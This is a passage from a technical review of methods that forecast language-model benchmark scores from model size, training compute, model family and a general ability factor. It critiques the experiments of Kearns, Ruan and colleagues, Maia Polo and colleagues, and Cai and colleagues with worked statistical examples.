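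The slope of ability on log size can be stable even when size explains little of the variation in ability. Suppose that log size, in powers of ten, has a standard deviation of 0.5, and that ability has a variance of 1 among models of equal size. With a slope of 1.05, size adds 1.05² × 0.25 = 0.28 to the variance, or 22% of the total. With enough models and questions, researchers could estimate the slope almost exactly, but size would still leave 78% of the variance unexplained.

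*AI Cartography* also finds that the average effect of size accounts for 13.5% of all variation in the benchmark scores themselves. Much of that variation exists only because some benchmarks are harder than others, and excluding it raises the share to 26%. A third figure, 40%, includes differences in the effect of size between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of post-training. The paper's appendix suggests that size is "nearly all you need" to explain rankings when nothing else is controlled for. But 26% is the most relevant figure for comparing models across benchmarks, and it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

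The effect of model size on observed scores also varied much more than its effect on the general factor. Across benchmarks, contributors and other groupings, the standard deviation of the slope was 94% of its average. Benchmarks were the largest source of this variation, at 30%. A scaling law fitted to one benchmark may therefore predict scores on another poorly, even though general ability rises steadily with size.

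### Differences among models of equal size

A general factor can correlate strongly with model size and still capture differences in ability between models of the same size. Among children aged 6 to 16, for example, vocabulary, arithmetic and memory all improve with age, so a general factor estimated from the whole group would correlate strongly with age. But some ten-year-olds do better than others on all three tests, and the factor would also reflect those differences.

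Kearns's dominant factor is similar. Model size explained 47% of its variance, a correlation of about 0.69. If the factor has a standard deviation of 1, models of the same size have a standard deviation of √0.53 = 0.73. The typical gap is 1.41 between two randomly chosen models and 1.03 between two models of the same size, so matching models on size reduces the gap by only about a quarter.

Correlations of this strength are also too weak for size to rank models reliably. If both quantities are normally distributed, the larger of two randomly chosen models would have the higher factor score about 74% of the time. With the 25% shared variance that Ilić and Gignac found, the figure would be 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

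Measurement error could account for some of the remaining variation, but probably not most of it. If the factor's reliability were only 0.79, as in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, correcting for noise would raise the share explained by size from 47% to 60%. The correction should be smaller here because this factor is estimated from 19 subtasks, which likely makes it more reliable than that paper's factor, estimated from six benchmarks.

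A measure of scale that includes training tokens might explain considerably more of the dominant factor than model size does. Log compute fits the factor closely within each model family that Ruan and colleagues compared. But families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so compute alone does not explain the factor across all models.

The dispute is partly about words. If larger models are better at reasoning, a valid measure of reasoning must correlate with size, so the correlation is not evidence against the measure. Showing that the factor is only a proxy for size would require showing that models of equal size do not differ in any general way. The correlation of 0.48 that remains after removing the effect of size suggests that they do differ.

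### Shared base models

That remaining correlation could also arise because fine-tuned versions of the same base model inherit its strengths, so the base model is a common cause of their scores on every benchmark. This explanation involves neither size nor a general ability that varies from model to model.

Suppose the Leaderboard contained only two base models of equal size, A and B, with 100 fine-tuned versions of each. Better training data puts A one unit ahead of B on every benchmark, and fine-tuning adds independent changes to each score with a variance of 0.25. The difference between the base models also contributes a variance of 0.25, so any two benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, which is about the level Kearns found after removing size. The 200 entries would contain only one comparison between independently trained models, even though they would appear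 to be strong evidence of a general factor.

Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication and warn that it makes results look too precise and favors the structure of the most common families. Their control for contributors addresses it only partly, because many contributors fine-tune the same base model and one contributor may use several. They did not include a separate effect for each base architecture when estimating how ability depends on size.

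Near copies of models are unlikely to explain the general factor completely. Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models before their analysis, and the average correlation between tests was still 0.73. However, that figure includes the effect of model size. Kearns's figure of 0.48 excludes size but includes near copies. Among distinct models of equal size, the average correlation between tests could be lower than either figure.

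## Does using size improve prediction on unseen tasks?

A forecaster can use capability estimates without settling what the dominant factor means, but needs to know whether estimates that take model size into account predict scores on new tasks more accurately. Kearns tested this in a second experiment with the same 4,395 Leaderboard models and 19 BBH subtasks.

### Predicting a hidden subtask

For each hidden subtask, Kearns estimated five capabilities from the other 18 subtasks. Kearns then fitted a linear regression to the lowest 80% of the hidden scores (about 3,500 models) and used it to predict the top 20% (about 880 models).

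Kearns estimated the capabilities once with the structured capabilities model, which also uses parameter count, and once with PCA, as Ruan and colleagues did. For comparison, Kearns used a version of Owen's law to predict the hidden scores from parameter count alone.

| Method | Average MSE, lowest 80% | Average MSE, top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| PCA | 0.907 | 1.473 |
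| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Size alone was the least accurate method on all 19 subtasks. Scores on 18 similar tasks are much more useful for prediction than a parameter count. A forecaster who has those scores usually knows the model's size too, so it is more useful to ask whether adding size to the scores improves the prediction.

The structured capabilities model's average error was about a fifth lower than PCA's on the top 20%, and it was more accurate on 12 of the 19 subtasks. Kearns concludes that the model generalizes better to new tasks, but reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

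### One subtask provides most of the gain

Kearns published the errors for each subtask, so we can check where the average gain comes from. The calculations below use those errors but are not part of the thesis. The table shows the four subtasks on which the structured model gained most, the median subtask, and the two on which it lost most.

| Hidden subtask | MSE, structured model | MSE, PCA | Gain over PCA |
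|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | 5.879 | 10.087 | 4.208 |
| Navigate | 0.504 | 1.260 | 0.756 |
| Web of lies | 4.835 | 5.500 | 0.665 |
| Ruin names | 0.351 | 0.974 | 0.623 |
| Penguins in a table | 0.082 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Object counting | 0.661 | 0.470 | −0.191 |
| Sports understanding | 1.612 | 1.379 | −0.233 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.156 | 1.473 | 0.317 |

Temporal sequences, a puzzle about when someone was free during the day, accounts for about 70% of the total gain. Without it, the average gain falls from 0.317 to 0.101. Without the four subtasks with the largest gains, PCA has a slightly lower average error than the structured model. Removing only the structured model's best results biases the comparison against it, but the average gain is still only 0.04 on the 11 subtasks that remain when we also remove the four on which PCA did best. The median gain is about 0.01.

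The reported p-value matches a t-test that treats the two sets of 19 errors as unrelated samples. This test can easily miss a real difference because some subtasks are far harder to predict than others. Comparing the methods within each subtask removes this variation. A paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.18. A sign test, which only counts the subtasks on which each method has the smaller error, gives p ≈ 0.36, meaning that equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed 12 to 7 about 36% of the time.

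If the gains on other subtasks varied as much as these do, a test would need about 75 subtasks to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.317, but BBH has only 23.

The difference in error is smaller but more consistent on the lowest 80% of scores. The structured model did better on 15 of the 19 subtasks (p ≈ 0.02 in a sign test), although its average error was only 5% lower. The regressions were fitted to these same scores, but with five coefficients and about 3,500 models, overfitting should be negligible. The structured model therefore probably has a small real advantage within the range of the fitting data. All of these p-values are approximate because the 19 tests use the same models and largely the same known scores.

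The averages also depend on the units, because Kearns measures errors on the converted scale. The conversion divides by α, the slope of each subtask's curve. Kearns does not say where these slopes come from, but they are presumably those of the fitted size curves. If so, a subtask whose scores rise only gradually with model size gets more weight in the average. Halving α doubles every error on the converted scale and quadruples the MSE, even if the errors in percentage points stay the same.

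The temporal sequences task has a large influence on the average partly because both methods predicted it badly. Its root-mean-square errors are 2.42 for the structured model and 3.18 for PCA. If α is 1, the difficulty is 0 and a model's true score is 0.95, forecasts that are too low by these amounts would be 0.66 and 0.53. The structured model's forecast is better, but few people would find either useful.

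### The missing comparison

Even a clear win over PCA would not show that model size improves predictions, because the two methods differ in three ways.

| Method | Uses size | Has an error term for each subtask | Converts the known scores | Tested on hidden subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Factor model without size | No | Yes | Yes | No |
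| PCA on converted scores | No | No | Yes | No |
| PCA on raw scores | No | No | No | Yes |

The direct test would compare the first two rows, which differ only in whether they use size. Kearns fitted the factor model without size in the first experiment but did not use it to predict hidden subtasks. The versions with and without size had nearly the same factors, so their predictions would probably be similar. The survey statisticians' formula also implies this, since it gives size little weight once 18 scores are known.

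Converting the known scores could explain part of the gain. Suppose one pair of models scores 0.50 and 0.58 on a known four-option task, and another pair scores 0.90 and 0.98. Both gaps are 0.08 on raw scores, but on the converted scale, with a slope of 1, they are 0.45 and 1.73. Kearns converts the hidden scores for both methods but gives PCA the known scores in raw form. PCA therefore has to predict widely spaced values from inputs bunched together near the top of the range, where many of the test models score. A linear regression cannot correct for this. Kearns follows Ruan and colleagues in applying PCA to raw scores, so the comparison is a fair test of their procedure, but the difference in inputs makes it harder to tell why the procedure did worse.

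Kearns also expected PCA to predict less well because its components absorb the effect of model size. The first component did explain at least 73% of the variance in every run. But that alone can't make the predictions worse, because the regression would make the same predictions if the five components were rotated to explain equal shares of the variance.

Adding log parameter count to the PCA regression as a sixth predictor would be a simple test of whether size improves prediction. Repeating the experiment with only one or five known subtasks would also help, because size should matter most when few of a model's scores are known.

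### Bias from splitting models by score

Splitting the models by their scores on the hidden subtask tests whether a method can extrapolate to better performance, but it also distorts the regression. Highly capable models that happen to do well on the hidden subtask go into the test set, while those that do unexpectedly badly stay in the fitting data. The regression therefore underestimates how much scores rise with capability.

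The size of this bias depends on how good the predictor is. Suppose that the predictor and the hidden scores are normally distributed and that the predictor explains a share R² of the variance in the scores. Removing the top 20% of scores leaves 58% of their variance, and the fitted slope is then the true slope multiplied by

0.58 / (1 − 0.42 × R²)

The table shows the effect on forecasts for the top 20% of models, measured in standard deviations from the average of all models. These models' actual average is 1.40.

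| R² | Fitted slope / true slope | Average forecast, true line | Average forecast, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.26 | 1.12 |

Even the true line forecasts scores that are too low, because the test set includes the models that did better than expected from their capabilities. The biased slope makes this worse, especially for weak predictors. With an R² of 0.3, the fitted line predicts average scores for the best fifth of models.

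The biased slopes particularly hurt the forecasts from size alone, because parameter count explained only 12% to 52% of the variation in each subtask. The experimental design therefore accounts for some of the large gap between size alone and the other two methods, and it could also exaggerate a small difference between the structured model and PCA. A split by parameter count would avoid this bias and come closer to testing what developers want to know, which is how larger models will perform.

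Fine-tuned versions of the same base model can also appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test set less novel than it looks. A regression with five coefficients can't memorize individual models, so this probably doesn't favor either method by much.

### Forecasts of emergent abilities

Ruan and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and usually split their models by training compute. They began with four tasks from BIG-bench: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had described abilities like these as emergent, meaning that small models seem to lack them and larger models acquire them suddenly.

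For the two language tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then used them to predict the performance of the other 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because many of the smaller models could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly. They also removed GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, from the benchmarks used to estimate capabilities.

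Predictions from three capabilities were more accurate than those from training compute on all four tasks. Predictions from parameter count were less accurate than those from compute, probably because model families differ so much in the amount and quality of their training data. The same ranking held on three further tasks, although the predicted curve did not closely match the actual trend on one of them, converting text to phonetic symbols.

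The fitted curve for unscrambling words shows how an ability can seem to appear suddenly:

score = σ(2.00 × log₁₀ C − 6.11)

C is the compute, in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, that a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model's capabilities. The predicted score is 0.09 for a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B (C = 84), 0.01 at a tenth of that C, and 0.43 at ten times that C. Someone who tested only a few models could mistake this smooth curve for a sudden jump.

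The split by compute avoids the biased slopes, but it puts the compute forecasts at a different disadvantage. They always have to extrapolate, because every test model used more compute than any model in the fitting data. Forecasts from capabilities often don't have to extrapolate. For example, BLOOM is in the test set because of its high training compute, but its MMLU score is only 0.31. Phi-2, which is in the fitting data for the language tasks, scored 0.58 with far less compute.

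Ruan and colleagues checked whether the choice of cutoff mattered by varying the share of models in the test set from 5% to 60% for each of the four tasks, splitting the models once by compute and once by score. Predictions from the capabilities had much lower overall error than those from compute in seven of the eight cases, so the disadvantage for compute is unlikely to explain the whole result.

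Compute predicted the average score across all BBH tasks better than it predicted scores on individual tasks. Ruan and colleagues call its predictions of the average reasonable and suggest that averaging removes noise from individual tasks. That noise may help explain why parameter count did so badly in Kearns's experiment, where each forecast was for a single subtask. The capabilities still predicted the average more accurately than compute, which did not predict the unusual results of the Phi models.

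The forecasts that Ruan and colleagues published in advance also held up fairly well. They tested the forecasts on 20 models from eight families released after May 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were accurate for the four emergent tasks. For GSM8K, they were somewhat off when models had to answer without working through the problem first, but they were still better than predictions from compute.

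These results are strong evidence that scores predict performance on new tasks better than compute does. But Ruan and colleagues did not test scores and compute together, so their work, like Kearns's experiment, does not show whether adding scale improves a forecast that already uses scores.

### Forecasts of agent tasks

Ruan and colleagues also predicted results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model must take a series of actions, such as using a computer or playing a game. They could not compare these predictions with ones based on compute, because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not published how much compute they used. The forecasts are therefore evidence that scores can predict agent performance, but not that they do so better than scale.

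For each benchmark, the researchers held out the 10% of models with the highest scores. The test set included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts were accurate, although the held-out models scored more than 10% higher than any model used for fitting. When the researchers held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low. Splitting the models by score would bias the forecasts downward, but with so few models other explanations are possible.

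Programming ability (HumanEval) had the largest weight on both benchmarks, followed by general knowledge (MMLU) on AgentBench and arithmetic (GSM8K) on AgentBoard. Scores can be more informative than size, since CodeLlama 7B and Yi 6B are close in size but far apart on both HumanEval and MMLU.

### Forecasts for models without scores

A developer needs scale to predict how a planned model will do on a new task. Maia Polo and colleagues make this prediction by first fitting Sloth to leaderboard scores to estimate each existing model's capabilities. They then fit a logistic curve that predicts scores on the new task from these capabilities. For the planned model, they use Sloth to estimate capabilities from its parameter count, training tokens and family, and use the curve to convert them into a score.

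The researchers tested the procedure on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, leaving both out of the data used to fit Sloth. They report "decent accuracy" in forecasting both versions' scores on HumanEval and the instruction-tuned version's score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. Reasoning was by far the most important capability for HumanEval, while EQ-Bench depended on both reasoning and knowledge.

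The evidence is limited to two forecasts on one benchmark and one on the other, all for the same underlying model. Only 15 models had EQ-Bench scores, including the target, so the researchers had to estimate four coefficients (one for each of the three capabilities, plus a constant) from 14 models.

A third test, on AgentBench, worked only after Maia Polo and colleagues simplified Sloth by removing the family intercepts to avoid overfitting. The estimated capabilities then depended only on parameters and training tokens. A family effect can therefore make a forecast worse when there is too little data to estimate both the effect and its relationship to the new task.

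Sloth can also predict the benefit of letting a model try a problem several times. Maia Polo and colleagues used data on ten models that had made repeated attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark. For each problem, they used seven of the models to estimate how the chance of a correct answer depends on capabilities. They then predicted the results of the largest Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia models. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

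1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over all problems gives the forecast. Estimating p separately for each problem is important because using the average p for every problem would make the forecast too high. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another. With ten attempts at each, it will solve 55% of them on average. Using the average chance of 25.5% for both would give 95%. The predictions for all three models were close to the actual results, but the data used to fit Sloth included scores on the hardest MATH problems, so this was not an entirely new task.

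Maia Polo and colleagues also compared Sloth with the method of Ruan and colleagues on HumanEval and EQ-Bench. This time, both methods had Llama 3 70B's scores on the standard benchmarks. Sloth also used the model's size, training tokens and family, while the other method estimated capabilities from scores alone. Their errors on the new tasks were similar. With so few target models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, and the methods differ in more than their use of scale. But the result is consistent with size adding little once a model's scores on several related benchmarks are known.

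## Does it improve prediction for unseen model families?

Researchers hold out a model family to test forecasts for models that have not been trained yet. The main tests still give the forecasting method data from at least one small model in that family, so they measure how well it predicts the scores of the family's larger models. Forecasts for an entirely new family are harder, and there is less evidence on them.

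### Predicting a family from its smallest model

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on the 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Leaderboard. Their data cover 30 families, 28 with results on version 1 and 17 with results on version 2. For each family, they fitted Sloth to the other families plus that family's smallest model, then predicted the scores of its remaining models.

The Sloth paper compared Sloth with four simpler methods. The first, Owen's law, predicts scores from compute and treats all families alike. The second adds a separate intercept for each family on each benchmark. The third adapts the PCA approach of Ruan and colleagues by fitting straight lines from log compute to the principal components, then converting the predicted components back into scores. The fourth uses parameters and tokens, as Sloth does, but fits each benchmark separately instead of linking them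 through shared capabilities.

The table shows the MAE on version 1, in percentage points, for two of the families. The researchers revealed only the 2-billion-parameter model for Gemma and the 6-billion-parameter model for Yi-1.5. The PCA method and both versions of Sloth use three dimensions, and Sloth learns its link functions from the data.

| Method | Family intercept | Gemma | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
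| Owen's law | No | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Sloth with a common intercept | No | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Compute | Yes | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| PCA plus compute | Yes | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Size and tokens, separate benchmarks | Yes | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Sloth | Yes | 6.6 | 1.7 |

Adding a family intercept to Owen's law removed almost four fifths of the error for Yi-1.5 but made the forecast slightly worse for Gemma. One small model is therefore only sometimes very useful for predicting the scores of other models in its family.

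The last two rows are the closest test of whether shared capabilities improve the forecast, because both methods have the same inputs, family intercepts and learned link functions. Maia Polo and colleagues found that, across families, Sloth's errors were similar to or lower than those of the method with separate benchmarks. Shared capabilities add little accuracy here, although they let Sloth use about a third as many parameters.

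Sloth often beat the simpler methods, but not for every family. On version 1, its error for Llama 3 was 4.6 points, compared with 2.9 for compute with a family intercept. The PCA method often produced curves that were too flat and underestimated the larger models. Ruan and colleagues designed the original method for models that already have some scores, so these weak results are not evidence against it.

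### Giving each family its own slope

In a second experiment, Maia Polo and colleagues revealed the two smallest models of each family. Two points are enough to fit a line, so they could give the compute and PCA methods a separate slope as well as a separate intercept for each family.

The extra flexibility could make predictions worse. For Yi-1.5, the compute method's error rose from 2.3 to 6.5 points. Part of the rise could come from the test itself, since only the 34-billion-parameter model remained to be predicted. But the size-and-tokens method, which kept the same slopes for all families, had an error of 1.8 points in both experiments. The separate slope is therefore the more likely cause.

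The errors for Qwen2 were much larger:

| Method | Slope | Error for Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|
| PCA plus compute, three components | Separate for each family | 43.8 |
| Compute | Separate for each family | 18.5 |
| Size and tokens, separate benchmarks | Common | 6.0 |
| Sloth, three capabilities | Common | 4.8 |

Qwen2's two smallest models have 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and its largest has 72 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the second-smallest model to the largest is 3.5 times the distance between the two smallest, which magnifies errors as in the earlier Llama 2 example. The PCA method is especially vulnerable to this because it has no S-shaped curve to keep its forecasts between 0 and 1.

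Families may differ in how much they gain from scale, as the CodeLlama and Qwen scores suggested. But two small models are often not enough to measure the difference, and an average slope from other families can give a better forecast even if that slope is slightly wrong.

### Which families benefit from an intercept

The same experiment shows when it helps to treat a family's efficiency as a separate quantity. The table compares two variants of Sloth on eight of the 15 families tested on version 1. Both variants use three capabilities and a fixed logistic curve.

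| Family | Error with a common intercept | Error with a family intercept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| CodeLlama | 11.6 | 8.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 2 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen1.5 | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| Pythia | 1.7 | 6.6 |

The two families with the largest gains specialize in programming. Version 1 has no programming benchmark, so these families probably score lower on it than a typical family with the same resources would. This difference is visible even in a small member of the family, and the intercept applies it to the larger models.

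For four of the general-purpose families, the intercept made the forecast worse, probably because very small models score close to chance, where capability is hard to measure. Pythia's two smallest models have 70 million and 160 million parameters. On a test with four options, the difference between scores of 0.26 and 0.28 is 1.13 units on the unbounded scale, about ten times the difference between 0.60 and 0.62. A few lucky answers can therefore change the estimated efficiency of the whole family.

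The result also depends on the curve. When Sloth learned the link functions from the data, the family intercept reduced the error from 4.3 to 2.8 points for Llama 2 and from 6.6 to 4.8 for Qwen2, but still increased it from 7.4 to 8.3 for Qwen1.5. A wrong curve can make small models look unusually weak or strong for their size, and a family intercept would then extend that mistake to the larger models.

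### Forecasts without family data

The version of Sloth with a common intercept comes closest to forecasting an entirely new family. The family was not entirely unseen, because its smallest model remained in the fitting data. However, that model had little influence on the forecast because it was only one of many used to fit the common curve.

Maia Polo and colleagues describe this version as a strong alternative to Owen's law on some benchmarks, and in some cases its errors were close to those of the full version. Its error was lower than that of Owen's law for Yi-1.5 (6.1 points compared with 11.0) but higher for OLMo, another open family (10.0 compared with 7.3). Sloth's advantage over Owen's law could come from using parameters and tokens separately, from the shared capabilities or from the learned curves, and this comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

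The common intercept fails for unusual families, such as the programming models. A developer may know in advance that a planned model will specialize in code, but neither its parameter count nor its number of training tokens reflects this. Maia Polo and colleagues say the main limitation of Sloth's predictions is that they usually require a tested model from the same family.

### Comparing forecasts with and without capabilities

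Cai and colleagues compared their random-effects method with Sloth and with methods that don't model capabilities. Their ten target models were the largest in their data from the Qwen2, Yi-1.5, Llama 3, OLMo, SmolLM and Gemma 2 families, including four instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the average error over all 12 benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Method | Family term | Shared capabilities | MAE |
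|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (Owen's law) | No | No | 14.2 |
| Size and tokens | No | No | 11.0 |
| Compute | Yes | No | 4.8 |
| Size and tokens | Yes | No | 6.1 |
| Sloth, learned curves, three capabilities | Yes | Yes | 5.9 |
| Sloth, logistic curve, four capabilities | Yes | Yes | 7.6 |
| Cai and colleagues, four capabilities | Yes | Yes | 7.1 |

The most accurate method used compute and a family intercept, with no capabilities. Its lead over the best version of Sloth was small compared with the standard errors of 0.5 and 0.8 points, but its lead over the method of Cai and colleagues was clearer. Their method was better only on the MATH benchmark, where its error was 3.4 points compared with 8.2. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method slightly underperforms, but prefer it because its results are easier to interpret as skills.

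The family term made a much larger difference than the capabilities did, but the overall averages exaggerate its value. Much of the gap comes from IFEval, BBH, GPQA and MuSR, where Owen's law had errors of about 20 to 26 points. On the other eight benchmarks, the simple average error is 7.5 points for Owen's law and 3.9 with a family intercept, so the family term still nearly halves the error.

It is not entirely clear what data from each family the methods used. The paper says the researchers excluded the target models' families from the fitting data. But without any data from a family, they could not have estimated its intercept, and the improvement from 14.2 to 4.8 points would be hard to explain. The fit probably included smaller models from the same families, as it did in their other prediction experiment, so the results should not be read as a test on entirely new families.

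Sloth's results also varied with its settings. With learned curves, its average error was 11.7 points for two capabilities, 5.9 for three, 8.3 for four and 6.7 for five. The error on MATH reached 38.5 points with two capabilities. This supports the warning by Maia Polo and colleagues that learned curves may extrapolate badly. A forecaster choosing the number of capabilities in advance could not count on the best of these results.

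The comparison gives little evidence that treating family intercepts as random effects improves forecasts much. With four capabilities, the random-effects method had an error of 7.1 points and Sloth with the logistic curve had 7.6, each with a standard error of 0.7. The two methods also differ in how they model the scatter of scores. With targets from only six groups of related models, the test could easily miss a moderate improvement.

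### How reliable the prediction intervals are

In their other experiment, Cai and colleagues calculated 95% prediction intervals for the same ten models, fitting on data that included smaller models from the same families. They report that nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. Because some scores were missing, there were fewer than 120 comparisons across the ten models and 12 benchmarks. Correctly calibrated 95% intervals would miss about six scores in 120.

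The result is consistent with reliable intervals, but there are too few comparisons to tell whether their true coverage is 95% or, say, 90%. The comparisons are also not independent. A forecast that underestimates Llama 3 70B on one benchmark will probably underestimate it on related benchmarks, and may also underestimate the instruction-tuned version.

An interval can contain the actual score and still be too wide to be useful. If errors were normally distributed with an average size of 7.1 points, a 95% interval would have to extend about 17 points in each direction. For HellaSwag, where the average error was 2.1 points, it would extend about 5. These widths are illustrations based on the errors in the comparison of methods. The widths that the researchers calculated may differ, because they fitted the model separately for each target family in the interval experiment but removed all ten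 targets at once in the comparison, which left fewer large models to learn from.

These intervals are for the score of a larger model in a family with tested members. They do not show how often an interval would contain the score of a model from a new family. Testing that would require removing every member of a family from the data, forecasting their scores from the average family effect, and repeating this for many unrelated families.

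### Asking the new model a few questions

Once a model exists, a forecaster can test it on part of a benchmark instead of relying on its size or family. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) developed a method that uses other models' answers to choose which questions to ask and to determine how to turn the new model's answers into a forecast of its full score.

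The method selects questions that are informative about the full score but do not repeat what other selected questions already reveal. It measures both properties by mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated and rises as one reveals more about the other. The first question is the one with the highest mutual information with the full score. After that, the method repeatedly adds the question with the highest value of

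(mutual information with the full score) / (average mutual information with the questions already chosen)

Suppose question A has a numerator of 0.28 and a denominator of 0.20, while question B has 0.20 and 0.05. A is more informative on its own, but its ratio is 1.4, compared with 4 for B. The method chooses B because A mostly repeats information from the earlier questions.

It then predicts the full score with ridge regression, a weighted sum of the answers with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is important because there may be more questions than models to learn from. The preferred version, kernel ridge regression, also uses pairs of questions, so answering two difficult questions correctly can raise the forecast by more than the sum of their separate effects.

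Bowyer and colleagues tested the method on 448 models and seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on about 80 models and six benchmarks from HELM-Lite, a smaller version of Stanford's collection. It predicted scores and rankings more accurately than earlier methods, including one based on item response theory, when trained on 30 models and given 5% of the questions. Much of the improvement came from the regression, which also made the earlier methods more accurate when applied to the questions those methods had chosen. The new method did poorly when it had very few models to learn from.

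Its errors cannot be ranked against Sloth's, because it starts from answers by the target model itself. Even a random sample of questions gives a useful estimate without any information about scale or family. Suppose a model would answer 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a tester asks 5% of them at random. The typical error of the sample average depends mainly on how many questions that is:

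| Questions in the benchmark | Questions asked | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2.1 |

These errors would be the same for a model family unlike any in the fitting data. Sloth has no such evidence about its target, because it predicts the score before the model exists. The error measures also differ, because Bowyer and colleagues report the root-mean-square error as well as the MAE. For normally distributed errors, the root-mean-square error is about 25% larger than the MAE.

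Choosing the questions by regression makes the forecast depend somewhat on existing model families. The regression may give a large weight to a question that separates strong models from weak ones in those families. A new family could answer that question correctly because its training data contained it, and the forecast would then be too high. A random sample avoids this risk because it does not give special weight to questions that were informative in the past. Comparing both approaches on held-out families would show how much the learned weights depend on earlier models.

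A forecaster could also combine a forecast from scale with one from a sample of the model's answers. Scale helps when the sample is small but adds little when it is large, even for an unfamiliar family. If the forecast from scale has a typical error of 8 points, and its errors are independent of the sample's, weighting the two estimates by their precision would reduce the typical error from 6.8 to 5.2 points with 50 answers, but only from 2.1 to 2.0 with 500.

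### Related models in the fitting data

A family can look unseen even when the data contain closely related models under other names. For example, if Maia Polo and colleagues did not remove a base model when testing its instruction-tuned version, the scores of Llama 3 70B could influence the forecast for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

Such a leak would be much more serious if the two versions shared an intercept. In Sloth, they have separate intercepts, so the scores of one version do not directly determine the efficiency of the other, though those scores can still influence the common slopes and curves. Few models have 70 billion or more parameters, so scores from even one close relative could help set how high the fitted curves go at that size.

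Fine-tuned models from other developers are harder to classify. Maia Polo and colleagues include versions of Dolphin built on Yi-1.5 and Qwen2 in their data, as well as Dolly, which is based on Pythia. They record each model's original family, so all relatives can be removed together. However, their paper mentions excluding only base and instruction-tuned versions.

Cai and colleagues state a broader rule for their prediction intervals. When they predict Llama 3 70B Instruct, for example, they remove Llama 3 70B and everything derived from it. The rule covers only relatives of the same size, so smaller ones remain. The test requires a smaller relative to forecast a larger one, but there can be many of them.

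Their 285 models include seven that are either the Japanese-language version of Gemma 2 2B or edited copies of it, listed under at least six family names. A random-effects model treats these families as independent, although they mostly reflect the same base model.

This pseudo-replication could make forecasts for a new family look more certain than they are. If the 170 families in the data came from only 40 independently trained base models, and all versions of the same base model were equally efficient, the uncertainty about the average family effect would be about twice the statistical model's estimate (√(170/40) ≈ 2.1).

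Merged models, which combine the weights of several others, may not belong to any single family, so removing one parent's family can leave another parent's relatives in the fitting data. A strict test would have to group models by ancestry and remove every model related to the target.

Holding out a family does not show how well a method fitted today would predict the families that developers release next, because the fitting data can include models newer than the test family. Maia Polo and colleagues prevent this only within a line of related families. They never use Llama 3 to predict Llama 2, for example, but they allow the reverse, which is realistic because developers know the results of earlier versions when they plan a new one. For BLOOM, a test family from 2022, the fitting data still include models from 2024.

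## Which measure of scale fits current models?

Kearns measures scale by parameter count. Owen and Ruan et al. mainly use training compute, while Maia Polo et al. use parameters and training tokens as separate inputs. The choice matters more now than when most of the data was released, because leading models differ in ways that none of these measures captures.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

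The first two measures are special cases of the third. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so its logarithm is roughly log 6 + log N + log D. A compute law is therefore Sloth's equation with equal slopes for parameters and tokens and no product term. A law based on parameter count is the same equation without the token and product terms.

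The table applies all three to two models with the same training compute, 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The slopes are illustrative, and those for Sloth come from the earlier example. Only the gap between the two models matters.

| Measure of scale | Slopes | 8B parameters, 15T tokens | 80B parameters, 1.5T tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 | 1.04 | 2.19 | 1.15 |
| Compute | 0.4 for each input | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0 |
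| Parameters and tokens | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 for their product | 2.13 | 2.40 | 0.27 |

Which measure of scale fits best depends on the capability. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge, which they identified from ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, rose strongly with both size and training tokens. Parameter count would then be a reasonable measure for reasoning but a poor one for knowledge. However, Cai and colleagues' mathematics results cast some doubt on using parameter count for reasoning.

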